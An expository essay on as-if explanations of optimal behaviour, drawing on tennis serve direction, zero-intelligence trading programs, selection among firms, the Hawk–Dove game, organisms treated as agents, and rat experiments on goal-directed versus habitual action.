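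Game theorists disagree about what the 25% describes. On the most literal reading, the server randomises deliberately, for example by glancing at the stadium clock and serving left whenever the second hand is in the first quarter of the dial. Even years of studying her serves would not help the receiver predict her next one. But we have no reason to think that many players do this.

In 1973 John Harsanyi showed that players need not randomise. Suppose that before each serve the server notices something the receiver can't, such as how her shoulder feels, and that this changes her chance of winning with a left serve by anything from −1 to +1 percentage points, with every value equally likely. The receiver has a private reason of the same size for or against guarding left. Each of them now has a definite best choice on practically every point. In equilibrium, she serves left when her private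 reason favours it by more than about half a percentage point, which happens on 25.1% of serves, and he guards left on 51.2%. If we make the private reasons a tenth as big, the figures become 25.0% and 50.1%. The server always has a reason for her choice of side, but her serves look random to anyone who can't observe that reason.

On a third reading, which Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger developed in 1995, the 25% is the probability the receiver gives to the next serve going left. The server thinks he is equally likely to guard either side. Given those beliefs, neither can do better by changing what they do, even if she decided before the match to open with a serve to the left. On this reading, the theory predicts how often she will serve left over a whole match only if receivers adjust their beliefs to match what servers actually do.

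### Half a million serves

Mark Walker and John Wooders published the first test of the theory on professional sport in 2001. They compared how often each server won the point after serving left and after serving right, separately for each side of the court, using recordings of about 3,000 serves from ten famous men's matches. They could not reject the hypothesis that the two rates were equal. They also found that players switched direction too often to be choosing at random. But their samples were small. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025), which criticises this research, points out that the rates differed by 5% or more in 29 of their 40 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically significant.

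*Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) repeated the test with nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 matches, tracked by the Hawk-Eye camera system. The table gives the percentage of first-serve points that the server won.

| | After serving left | After serving right |
|---|---|---|
| Men, from the right of the court | 65.02 | 64.71 |
| Men, from the left of the court | 63.94 | 63.78 |
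| Women, from the right of the court | 57.93 | 56.64 |
| Women, from the left of the court | 56.55 | 55.97 |

Averages over so many players could hide differences that cancel out, so Gauriot and colleagues also tested each server in each match, separately for each side of the court. For men, this gave 7,198 comparisons of first serves. Win rates for serves to the left and right differed significantly at the 5% level in 5.06% of them, almost exactly what chance alone would produce. For women the figure was 5.35%, and a joint test of all the women's matches came close to rejecting equal win rates. Receivers of below-median rank accounted for this result. The server's win rates clearly differed by direction against them, but not against higher-ranked women.

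Gauriot and colleagues sorted the matches by the *receiver's* rank because how often the receiver guards each side determines whether the server's two directions are equally good. In the model, a receiver who guards left half the time makes them equal however the server behaves. Equal win rates are therefore evidence that receivers guard each side in the right proportion. To find out whether servers go left in the right proportion, we would need to compare how often receivers win when they guard each side, but the data don't include which side they guarded.

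Servers are slightly predictable, though, because both men and women switch direction too often. The average correlation between one serve and the next is −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women. Gauriot and colleagues estimate that a woman who serves right half the time overall has only a 34% chance of serving right again after a serve to the right. For a comparable man, the chance is 42%. Higher-ranked men switch less predictably than lower-ranked men, but rank makes no clear difference among women. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that mistakes do more harm in the men's game because serves are faster, so men who make them are less likely to reach the top tournaments.

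### Nadal's missing games

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, reach the opposite conclusion about players at the very top of men's tennis. For ten server-receiver pairs, they estimated the server's chance of getting each kind of serve in, and of winning the rally if it went in. They included serves aimed at the receiver's body as well as to his left and right. They also allowed these chances to depend on where the server had aimed his previous first serves, since repeating a movement may make it easier, an effect they call muscle memory. Then they worked backwards from the end of a service game to find, for each score, the direction that gave the server the best chance of winning the game.

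Anderson and colleagues estimate that if Rafael Nadal had followed this plan against Novak Djokovic, and Djokovic had kept receiving as before, Nadal would have won 91.5% of his service games instead of 71%. They estimate that Djokovic, serving to Nadal, would have won 93.7% instead of 83%. In equilibrium no such improvement would be possible, and they reject equilibrium for all ten pairings.

They find much more than earlier researchers partly because tennis scoring magnifies small advantages. If all points are alike, a server who goes from winning 50% of her points to winning 55% goes from winning 50% of her games to winning 62.3%, so a difference too small to detect in single points may be easy to detect in whole games.

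Muscle memory matters even more. When Anderson and colleagues tested single points, they rejected equal win rates for nine of the ten pairings if they took previous serves into account, but for only two if they didn't. Suppose that after a left serve, a player wins 70% of points by going left again and 60% by going right. After a right serve, these figures are reversed. If she goes each way equally often in both situations, each direction wins 65% overall, and a test that pools the two situations won't reject equal win rates, even though she could win 70% by never switching direction.

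*Minimax Under Pressure* reports a similar result after separating points by importance. The ten best servers of 2010 to 2015 had unequal win rates, and they saved their best serves for the big points. The differences disappeared when points were not separated this way. In the 1980 Wimbledon final, which the paper also describes, John McEnroe sent about half his serves from the left side of the court to Björn Borg's forehand, but only a fifth when he was a point from losing the game. By the end of the fourth-set tie-break, Borg was moving across to his backhand side before McEnroe served. The paper acknowledges that saving a good serve may be wise if receivers would otherwise get used to it, so unequal win rates need not be a mistake.

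The 91.5% is harder to believe than the finding that directions are not always equally good. If all points are alike, a server who wins 71% of his games wins about 59% of his points, and one who wins 91.5% of his games wins about 71% of his points. That is a huge improvement from aiming differently. For eight of the ten pairings, Anderson and colleagues could not detect any effect of previous serves on the outcome of the next, although their rejection of equal win rates on single points depends heavily on allowing for such an effect. A plan that always picks the direction with the best estimate will also sometimes pick one that only looked good by luck. They checked this by trying the plan on 500 randomly altered versions of their estimates, and most of the gain remained, but these versions were all centred on the original estimates and would share their errors. Anderson and colleagues advise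 players against adopting the plan, because receivers would eventually learn it, and they say that the ultimate test would be an experiment on court.

### Good choices, mistaken beliefs

Anderson and colleagues also investigated why servers do worse than they could. A short planning horizon does very little harm. If Nadal had known his true chances, he would have won as many games against Djokovic by thinking only about the current point as by planning for the whole game.

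They then worked out what each server would have to believe about his chances for his actual serves to make sense. In most pairings, they found beliefs that made his serves close to optimal, but those beliefs were inaccurate. They concluded that servers lose games mainly because they misjudge their own strengths and the receiver's, not because they can't optimise.

Anderson and colleagues didn't ask Nadal or other servers what they believed, but inferred their beliefs by assuming that servers mostly act sensibly on them. They allowed for passing influences on the choice of side, including hidden reasons of Harsanyi's kind, and found that these were small. But if a player served left out of superstition, they would tend to infer that he believed left serves win. Economists would face the same difficulty if they tried to infer Franz's beliefs from his trip to Starbucks. The evidence that players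 needn't think far ahead is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on knowing what anyone believes.

### Billiard players and leaves

Gauriot and colleagues' results fit the theory well, but they don't suggest that the players were doing algebra. Economists usually reply that the theory doesn't imply that they were. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage defended expected utility theory as an as-if model, and compared the people it describes to an expert billiard player. Friedman used the example again in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). We can predict the expert's shots very well by supposing that he knows the formulas for the paths of the balls, judges the angles accurately by eye and does the sums in an instant. Friedman didn't think that billiard players do this. He was confident in the prediction because a player who couldn't somehow get much the same results wouldn't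 be an expert.

By the same argument, a server who couldn't vary her serves well wouldn't be a professional. But she only has to vary them well enough to beat her rivals, who may be making the same mistakes. If Anderson and colleagues are even partly right, the best players in the world lose many service games they could have won, so their success alone doesn't show that they serve close to optimally.

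Friedman's other example was a tree. He suggested that we can predict where its leaves will be densest by supposing that each leaf tries to get as much sunlight as it can, knows the relevant laws of physics and can move instantly to any free spot. This correctly predicts more leaves on the sunny side. As Friedman said, leaves don't try to do anything. They grow better where there is more sun.

If leaves pass the as-if test, passing it can't show that a billiard player has a goal, let alone that he acts intentionally. A correct prediction may still be enough for someone who only wants to know where the leaves are. To tell the player and the leaves apart, we have to change their circumstances. If we turn a potted tree round, its leaves may bend towards the light over the next few days, but none will move to another branch. If we tell the billiard player that he now has to use a different pocket,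 he walks round the table and plays a different shot. He can also tell us which pocket he is aiming for, even if he knows no formulas.

Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, goes further than Friedman. Behavioural economists often criticise traditional theories for describing calculations that nobody makes, and claim that their own models describe how people actually think. Moscati argues that their models have the same fault. The best-known one, cumulative prospect theory, requires people to distort the probabilities of gains and losses before they multiply and add, and he remarks that even experts find the sums hard. He makes the same criticism of models built from rules of thumb, many of which also require more arithmetic than people seem to do. He leaves out game theory for lack of room, but believes his arguments apply there too.

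He also rejects the idea that people do the calculations unconsciously. We can't observe such calculations by introspection, so he thinks our only evidence for them is that they fit people's choices. But that is also the only evidence for an as-if model, so calling the calculations unconscious adds nothing. He would rather say that they take place in the theorist's conscious mind.

Unlike many defenders of as-if models, Moscati thinks the models can explain choices as well as predict them. A story about utilities helps economists organise their thinking and work out what would happen if something changed, even if the story is not true. He calls his position "as-if mentalism" because he wants to keep talking about preferences and beliefs without claiming that people have the ones in the model.

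He is surely right that no server computes an equilibrium, but unconscious processes sometimes leave evidence besides the final choice. A fielder in baseball or cricket could catch a high ball by working out where it will land and running there. Or, without calculating the landing point, he could watch the ball and adjust his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays roughly constant, which will also bring him to the right place. The two methods produce different paths across the field, so a researcher with a camera can test which one a fielder uses.

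A rule can also be much simpler than the calculation that justifies it. Anderson and colleagues' model has 298 combinations of score and previous serves, but its plan for Djokovic against Nadal was generally to aim first serves at Nadal's backhand and hit second serves wide. A coach could explain that during a change of ends, and Djokovic could follow it without knowing the calculation behind it.

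### What the server does on purpose

Suppose the server in the model goes left and wins the point with an ace. She wanted to win it, she chose the serve for that purpose, and it worked because she hit the ball where she meant to. So she won the point intentionally, even though her chance beforehand was only about 65%. If she had mishit the ball off the frame of her racket and it had landed in by luck, she would have got what she wanted, like Davidson's climber, but she wouldn't have won the point intentionally.

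She also served left on purpose. If someone asks her why, she might say that the receiver was standing too far over, or she might say "no particular reason", which Anscombe would accept as an answer. In equilibrium the second answer is sensible, because serving right would have been just as good. Similarly, someone who takes one of twenty identical tins of tomatoes from a shelf takes that tin on purpose, even though she has no reason to prefer it to the others. The server's wish to win explains why she served as well as she could, but not why she served left rather than right.

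The 25% is different because it describes a long series of serves, not any single serve. A server who uses the stadium clock intends to keep to the 25%, as does one whose coach has told her to go left about one time in four. Most players probably intend something vaguer, such as being unpredictable. The tendency to switch too often would fit this, since people trying to look random often alternate too much. But Anderson and colleagues show that muscle memory could produce the same pattern even in equilibrium, so we can't infer the intention from the serves.

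A server can also arrive at the right mix without having any view about it. Suppose she has improved her left serve through practice, and receivers have begun to guard against it. Whenever she notices a receiver leaning left, she serves right. By the end of the season she may have gone from 25% left serves to the theoretically optimal 20%. She chose each serve deliberately, but might be surprised to learn that she was using her improved serve less.

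## Traders, firms and animals: optimal results nobody aims at

A tennis server may not know that she is sending the right share of her serves to the left, but she is trying to win. Good results can come about even when nobody is trying to do well. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people in an experimental market with programs that bid at random, and the market was still almost perfectly efficient.

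### Bidding at random

The market was a double auction, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade happens whenever a bid meets an asking price. Suppose three people each want one concert ticket and three others each have one to sell. The buyers value a ticket at £10, £8 and £5. The lowest prices the sellers would accept, which economists call their costs, are £2, £4 and £7. If the £10 buyer pays the £2 seller £6, each gains £4. Another price would split this £8 differently but wouldn't change the total.

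The six traders can gain at most £12 between them, which happens if the £10 and £8 buyers get the tickets of the £2 and £4 sellers. If all six trade, they gain only £10, because the buyers' values add up to £23 and the sellers' costs to £13. A market's efficiency is its actual gains divided by the largest possible gains, so it is 10/12, or 83%, when all six trade. In the textbook account, markets reach 100% because everyone trades at an equilibrium price. At £6, for example, exactly two buyers want to buy and two sellers want to sell.

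Gode and Sunder compared business students with two kinds of program, which they called zero-intelligence traders. Each market had six buyers and six sellers, and prices could run from 1 to 200. The unconstrained programs picked any price at random. The constrained programs did too, but a buyer never bid more than its value and a seller never asked for less than its cost. Neither kind had any memory, learned or looked for a better deal. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the average efficiencies, in percent, for five markets with different values and costs.

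| Market | Unconstrained programs | Constrained programs | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| 3 | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) recalls that he and Gode were convinced the constrained programs succeeded because of bugs. They spent months looking for bugs and found many, but none that changed the result.

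The ticket market shows how random bidding can do so well. Suppose a seller is asking £4. The £10 buyer bids a random amount from £0 to £10, so its next bid has a 60% chance of reaching £4. The chance is 50% for the £8 buyer and only 20% for the £5 buyer. The buyers with the most to gain therefore tend to trade first. Ladley's *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (2012) reviews later work in which Gode and Sunder traced the other causes of waste. The no-loss rule prevents trades that destroy value, and repeated rounds of bidding give traders time to find profitable trades they missed at first.

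Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction is efficient largely because of its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. The survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) still draws much the same conclusion from their results.

### Whose rule is the no-loss rule?

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the no-loss rule isn't part of the market's structure. An auctioneer may refuse a bid from someone who can't pay. But if a buyer with £20 in her purse values a ticket at £10, the auctioneer can't know this and has no reason to stop her bidding £15. If she never bids more than £10, that is because she won't make herself worse off. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the market's efficiency depends on a small amount of rationality in the traders.

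They are right about where the rule belongs. But refusing to lose money requires much less than maximising profit, and Gode and Sunder did show that a market can be efficient without maximisers. Gjerstad and Shachat themselves cite an earlier theorem by Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter, who proved, roughly, that random trading will eventually use up all the possible gains if people propose only trades that don't hurt them.

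The random traders were much worse at finding the equilibrium price. In Gjerstad and Shachat's simulations, the standard deviation of prices within a typical trading period was 8.53 for constrained programs and 1.70 for people. For programs that learned from earlier bids which prices others were likely to accept, it was 1.74. In *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box* (Gode, Spear and Sunder, 2004), random traders exchanged two goods until no further exchange could benefit both sides. They ended up near the competitive equilibrium, but not at it.

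The result also depends on an auction rule that Gode and Sunder described as a simplification. After every trade, they cancelled all outstanding bids and asking prices, so the remaining traders had to pick new ones. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, simulated markets of 200 constrained traders with and without this rule. Average efficiency was 91.0% with it and 49.7% without it. Without the rule, each trader had only one chance to name a price, so a buyer who happened to bid very low was stuck with that bid. LiCalzi and colleagues found that cancelling only some of the bids could work as well, so real markets needn't cancel them all, but random traders do need many chances to name a new price.

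Cleverer traders don't always make a market more efficient. In 1990 the Santa Fe Institute held a tournament for trading programs. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* describes how the winning program, by Todd Kaplan, let others do the bargaining, then tried to trade when the best bid and asking price were close together. In follow-up simulations, more profitable programs became more numerous. Once most traders were copies of Kaplan's program, market efficiency fell, presumably because too few were left to do the bargaining.

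### Firms that survive

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian explained how economists could predict what firms do even though managers, facing an uncertain future, can't know which decision will maximise profit. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which road it is can predict that all the traffic will soon be there. If the petrol moves to another road, stranded travellers on that road will start moving again, and the pattern of traffic will change although nobody has changed route. Similarly, firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses close, so an economist can predict what the survivors will be like without knowing what their managers intended.

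Alchian said only that the survivors make a profit and do better than their actual rivals, which is possible even if no firm does as well as it could. Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953, as part of his defence of as-if models. Managers may act out of habit or by chance, but if a firm happens to do what a well-informed profit-maximiser would, it will prosper and have money to expand. If it doesn't, it will lose money and need outside help to stay open. Friedman thought this gave economists good reason to treat firms as maximisers.

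Sidney Winter replied in 1964 that Friedman hadn't explained how the selection would work. Firms must keep the same habits long enough for selection to act on them, since a firm that grew because of one lucky decision may make a bad one next year. Profitable firms must also expand, which they won't if the owners spend the profits on themselves. Competition can only favour habits that some firm already has, so the most profitable way of running a bakery can't spread if nobody has found it.

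Even when firms meet these conditions, their growth can undo the result. Suppose some bakeries make 100 loaves a day and others make 200, because they always have. The first 100 loaves cost £1.50 each to make, and the next 100 cost £2.50 each because the staff have to work overtime.

| Price of a loaf | Daily profit from 100 loaves | Daily profit from 200 loaves |
|---|---|---|
| £3.00 | £150 | £200 |
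| £2.50 | £100 | £100 |
| £2.00 | £50 | £0 |

At £3 a loaf, the bakeries that bake 200 loaves earn more and open new branches. The extra bread brings the price down to £2, and at that price baking 200 loaves is the less profitable habit. Winter pointed out that Friedman's argument works only if the same firms are still maximising after the price changes, which nothing guarantees.

The price may eventually settle at £2.50, where both habits earn £100 and every bakery is maximising profit. But if flour then became more expensive, the bakeries would all keep making as many loaves as before, and the industry would adjust only as some of them closed. Selection can produce the same results as good management when firms grow and fail faster than conditions change. It is a much weaker reason to expect firms to respond correctly to a new tax next month, which economists often want to predict.

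### Hawks and doves

Natural selection has more time to act than competition between firms, and offspring inherit their parents' traits more reliably than firms keep their habits. But in nature too, a successful strategy changes the conditions for the whole population. John Maynard Smith and George Price began using game theory to study this in 1973, and the Hawk–Dove game became the standard example.

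Two animals of the same species meet over some food that is worth 2 units of fitness, which for now we can take to mean offspring. An animal that plays hawk fights until it wins or is hurt, and an injury reduces its fitness by 4. An animal that plays dove makes threats but runs away if the other attacks. Two hawks are equally likely to win, so each gets an average of (2 − 4)/2 = −1. Two doves don't fight, and each gets the food half the time, for an average of 1. The table gives the payoff to the first animal.

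| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Plays hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Plays dove | 0 | 1 |

Let h be the share of hawks in a large population whose members meet at random. The average payoffs are

hawk: −1 × h + 2 × (1 − h) = 2 − 3h

dove: 0 × h + 1 × (1 − h) = 1 − h

These are equal when h = ½. If hawks are rarer than that, they do better than doves and leave more offspring, so their share rises. If they are more common, they injure each other too often and their share falls. The share of hawks therefore returns to one half after a disturbance.

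A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone uses it, selection keeps out any rare alternative. Write E(S, T) for the payoff from playing S against T. Then S is stable if, for every alternative T, either

E(S, S) > E(T, S), or

E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T)

The second line matters when the newcomer does just as well against the usual strategy as that strategy does against itself. While the newcomer is rare, it seldom meets its own kind, but those few meetings break the tie.

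Neither always playing dove nor always playing hawk is stable, because a hawk among doves gets 2 while the doves get 1 from each other, and a dove among hawks gets 0 while the hawks get −1 from each other. Now suppose each animal follows strategy S, playing hawk half the time. Every strategy earns 0.5 against S, so we need the second condition. If a newcomer's strategy T is to play hawk with probability p, then E(S, T) − E(T, T) equals 2(½ − p)², which is positive unless p is also ½. So playing hawk half the time is evolutionarily stable.

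It is also a Nash equilibrium, and animals reach it without wanting to win or thinking about their opponents. Individual animals don't even need to vary their behaviour, because a population in which half always play hawk and half always play dove has the same average payoffs as one in which every animal plays each strategy half the time.

Selection doesn't make the population as well off as it could be. The average payoff for the whole population is

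h(2 − 3h) + (1 − h)(1 − h) = 1 − 2h²

The average payoff is 1 if all the animals are doves, but only 0.5 at the stable share. Somebody always gets the food, so the whole loss comes from injuries. A quarter of all meetings are between two hawks, and injury in each lowers the loser's payoff by 4, an average loss of 0.5 per animal. A population of doves would avoid these injuries, but the first hawk among them would get twice the payoff of its neighbours, and selection would spread hawks even as the average payoff fell.

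### When an organism is like an agent

Biologists often explain behaviour as if animals were trying to leave descendants. They may say, for example, that a female rat kills malformed pups because she knows that they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) argues that this way of talking can be useful even when the animal has no such thoughts. He also defended it in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, where he called it agential thinking.

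Okasha distinguishes treating an organism as an agent from treating natural selection as one. In a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Birch reports that Okasha is sceptical of the second, because selection isn't directed at a goal and doesn't reliably maximise anything except under restrictive assumptions. In the Hawk–Dove game, for example, selection can lower average fitness.

An organism is a better candidate, but only if it has what Okasha calls unity of purpose. A heart or a warning call has a function, but only the whole animal can want something or try to get it. So we should say what a meerkat is trying to do only if its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its fitness. Similarly, he says, we can no longer tell what a person is trying to achieve if their aims conflict badly enough or their actions keep defeating those aims.

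He gives three examples of what goes wrong without this unity:

- Some male fruit flies carry genes on the X chromosome that kill sperm carrying a Y chromosome. The flies produce far fewer sperm, but the genes spread because the surviving sperm all carry that X.
- An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs to the top of a blade of grass each evening and clamps itself there. This helps the fluke, which needs a sheep to eat the ant.
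- A gene in a female mouse, which Okasha made up but considers possible, causes her to kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. The gene could spread although the mouse loses offspring.

In the first two cases, a biologist would not find the reason by asking what the fly or the ant was trying to achieve. Okasha thinks such cases are exceptions, because most organisms have evolved ways to suppress conflicts between their genes. So when biologists treat an animal as an agent, they are relying on a real fact about it.

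But unity of purpose doesn't seem to be enough for agency. Birch points out that the parts of a watch all serve one purpose, yet nobody thinks of a watch as an agent. He would also require flexible behaviour, which gives an organism something like a choice between options. Wilson, also reviewing *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, doubts that unity can be a strict requirement, since people remain agents despite a good deal of inner conflict. Wilson's example is a plant whose mitochondrial genes make it male-sterile. We could still say that the plant "puts up with" this, which shows how easily we can save the idea of a single agent if we are determined to. That seems a reason to keep Okasha's condition, but as a matter of degree. The more often we have to say that an organism is "putting up with" its own parts, the less we learn from treating it as one agent.

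### Fitness and utility

Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, compares an organism's fitness to an agent's utility. A rational agent tries to maximise utility, and natural selection, metaphorically, tries to maximise fitness. We might therefore expect evolution to produce animals that maximise their expected number of offspring.

Birch describes an example, due to Arthur Robson, in which they don't. An animal can choose a gamble that gives it 1 or 9 offspring with equal probability, or one that gives it 1 or 8. Any expected-utility maximiser that prefers more offspring to fewer will choose the first. But suppose the result of the first gamble depends on the weather, so that all the animals that choose it have 9 offspring in a good year and 1 in a bad year. In the second gamble each animal has its own luck, so in a large population those that choose it average 4.5 every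 year. Over one good year and one bad year, the two types multiply by

first gamble: 9 × 1 = 9

second gamble: 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25

If offspring inherit their parents' choice, selection favours the second gamble in the long run. Birch describes this as a conflict of interest. Each animal would do better on average with the first gamble, but a gene with many carriers does better if their luck is independent. An investor with shares in many companies similarly worries mainly about risks that affect all of them. Birch also reports that in Okasha's model of this kind, selection leads animals to make Allais's choices. Okasha argues in his 2011 paper that evolution under risk is closer to theories that let agents weight outcomes by something other than their probabilities.

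The biologist Alan Grafen has spent much of his career defending the idea that natural selection produces individuals that act as if they were maximising fitness. His paper *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999) deals with choices like the second gamble. Biologists call these bet-hedging, because the animal accepts fewer offspring on average to avoid a shared disaster. Grafen proposes measuring reproductive success relative to the rest of the species, because nine offspring make up a smaller share of the future population in a year when everyone is doing well.

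Suppose half the animals choose each gamble. In a good year the population averages 6.75 offspring, and in a bad year 2.75. Dividing each type's offspring by that year's average gives its relative success.

| | Good year | Bad year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 1.33 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Second gamble | 0.67 | 1.64 | 1.15 |

The second gamble now has the higher expected value, so an animal that chooses it is maximising after all.

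This preserves the analogy, but the animal's objective function now depends on what the others choose as well as on its own offspring. A choice can also have the higher average relative success and still become rarer. Suppose almost all the others choose the second gamble. An animal that chooses the first has twice the average success in a good year and two ninths of it in a bad year, so its relative success averages 1.11, compared with about 1 for the others. But after one good year and one bad year, the share of animals choosing the first gamble falls to four ninths of what it was.

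Grafen's view fits the hawk-dove case better, because it concerns individuals. In the stable population, no animal could do better by changing its strategy, so each is maximising given what the others do, even though together they are worse off than a population of doves would be. Grafen also uses inclusive fitness to account for animals that help their relatives. This measure includes an animal's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. Birch mentions a Brazilian ant, *Forelius pusillus*, some of whose workers protect their sisters by sealing the nest from outside each evening, and then die in the cold.

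Grafen and Okasha both accept that biologists can often treat organisms as maximisers, but they disagree about how far theory can justify doing so. Grafen wants a general mathematical argument. According to Wilson, Okasha concludes that no theoretical result shows that selection maximises fitness in general, and that biologists have to rely on evidence about particular traits. The gamble example supports Okasha's view, since we had to know how the risks were shared before we could say what the animals would maximise.

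### Whose goal is it?

The share of hawks returns to one half much as the body returns to 37°C, but one half is not a goal of the population or of any animal in it. As Okasha explains, the philosopher Ernest Nagel judged goal-directedness by this kind of recovery, with an added condition to exclude things like a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The share of hawks seems more like the marble than like body temperature. The body has mechanisms that evolved because a steady temperature helps it survive, but no animal has a trait that evolved because it keeps the share of hawks at one half. Both hawks and doves would do better if there were fewer hawks.

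A double auction is harder to classify. It comes close to the largest possible gains with many different sets of buyers and sellers, and two traders who miss a profitable deal may still find each other later. But if the £5 buyer gets a ticket that should have gone to the £8 buyer, the auction can't correct this, because the programs don't resell. We could say that the process is directed at efficiency in the modest sense in which a thermostat is directed at a temperature. If somebody chose the rules to make trade efficient, that person has the goal in the full sense. The constrained programs don't have it in either sense, because they only avoid losses.

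The bakers have goals, such as making a living or keeping up a family tradition, but the price can settle at £2.50 without any of them aiming at maximum profit. A manager who checked the price of bread and flour every morning and changed the number of loaves accordingly would have profit as her own goal.

With animals, whose goal is being served depends on the trait. A healthy ant's foraging serves the ant's own fitness, while the climbing of an ant infected by a fluke serves the fluke's. Even when the goal is the individual's own, it is so only in an evolutionary sense. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and biologists may explain this by saying that the workers want the queen's offspring to survive instead. Okasha accepts this as a description of what the behaviour evolved to do, but he thinks a bee's nervous system is too simple, and its behaviour too rigid, for it to want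 anything.

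## Rats, chicks and pigeons: testing for intentional action

A honeybee's behaviour may be too rigid for the bee to want anything, but it is harder to tell whether a rat that has learned to press a lever for food acts intentionally. In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way to find out, which they restated and defended against critics in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). They argued that an animal's action deserves an intentional explanation only if there is experimental evidence that it results from a belief and a desire that together make it rational. For a lever press to qualify, the rat must believe that pressing the lever causes food to arrive, and it must want the food.

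This is close to Davidson's account of intentional action, but with an experiment for each half:

- To test for the belief, change what the action causes. If pressing stops producing food, or prevents it, the rat should learn to stop pressing.
- To test for the desire, change how much the animal values the outcome. If the rat no longer wants the food, it should press less, even if it has learned nothing new about the lever.

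Rats do fairly well on the belief test. Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of a reward in each second that it presses a lever, and no chance otherwise. The experimenter then adds free rewards, so that the chance is 5% every second whether or not the rat presses. Rewards still follow presses as often as before, but the rat would get just as many by sitting still. The psychologist L. J. Hammond reported in 1980 that rats press much less once free rewards make pressing pointless.

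### Food that made the rat ill

The standard test for the desire comes from Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them another kind that didn't depend on pressing. Then they taught each rat to dislike one of the two foods by letting it eat that food and then injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The experimental group learned to dislike the food from the lever, and the control group learned to dislike the free food.

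Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but delivered no food. The rats that had come to dislike the lever's food pressed less than the control group. Adams and Dickinson got this result in two experiments, one in which the rats received the two foods on separate days and one in which the foods alternated within each session. They also checked that the two groups' aversions were equally strong.

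The lever had to deliver nothing during the test, because if disgusting food had arrived, the rats might simply have learned that pressing had become unpleasant. With no food arriving, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now disgusting. Edward Thorndike's law of effect, an older theory, doesn't predict the difference between the two groups. Under this theory, a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and an action, so the rat presses when it sees the lever. That connection contains no information about which food the lever produces, so both groups should have pressed equally.

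Later experiments showed that a rat may need to discover that its tastes have changed. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes rats that fell ill only once after drinking sugar water. They kept pressing for it as much as before, unless the experimenters let them taste it again before the test. Adams and Dickinson's rats had already had this chance, because they ate the food several times while learning to dislike it. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, by Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, reports a similar result for hunger. Making rats less hungry didn't reduce their pressing in a test without food, unless they had previously eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry.

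Other researchers did find an effect without a second taste, and Balleine and his co-authors thought this depended on how close the action was to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and pressing a lever, and rewarded them with sugar water in a single session. Immediately afterwards, half the rats had an injection that made them ill. The others had the same injection six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, the first group performed the final action less often than the second group, but the earlier action just as often. In a second experiment, all the rats became ill immediately after the session, and half of them then tasted the sugar again. These rats performed the earlier action less often than the others, but the second taste made no difference to the final action.

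Balleine and colleagues conclude that the action a rat performs just before getting food depends partly on a direct reaction to signals of food, while an earlier action depends on the value the rat has learned to give the food by tasting it. An earlier action is therefore a better test of desire, because a rat may abandon the last one without having considered what it leads to.

### When an action becomes a habit

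In 1982 Adams found that rats pressed a lever less for a devalued food if they had made 100 rewarded presses in training, but not if they had made 500. Psychologists call the pressing of the rats with more training a habit, because the sight of the lever triggers it regardless of how much the rat now values the food.

Dickinson's explanation is that overtrained rats lose track of what pressing the lever does. At first a rat sometimes presses and gets food, and sometimes does something else and gets none, so it can tell that pressing makes a difference. Later it presses so steadily that it rarely experiences what happens when it doesn't. Meanwhile, every reward strengthens the connection between the lever and pressing it. This would also explain why, in Colwill and Rescorla's 1985 study, rats trained to perform two actions for two different rewards remained sensitive to devaluation even after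 long training. While performing one action, a rat can learn what happens when it doesn't perform the other.

The lecture notes *Training Effects* describe a similar result with children aged three and four, from a 2011 experiment by Klossek, Yu and Dickinson. Some children could always choose between two actions, each of which played a different video clip. Others had only one action available at a time, but performed each as often as the first group did. The experimenters then showed all the children one clip until they were tired of it. When both actions were available, the children who were used to choosing favoured the action that played the other clip, while the rest performed the two actions equally often.

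The same behaviour can be partly habitual and partly goal-directed. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, another set of lecture notes, points out that rats in these experiments press less for a devalued food but don't stop altogether. The decrease means the pressing isn't purely habitual, but rats guided only by their current desires would have had no reason to continue. So the question of whether the rats press intentionally may not have a yes-or-no answer.

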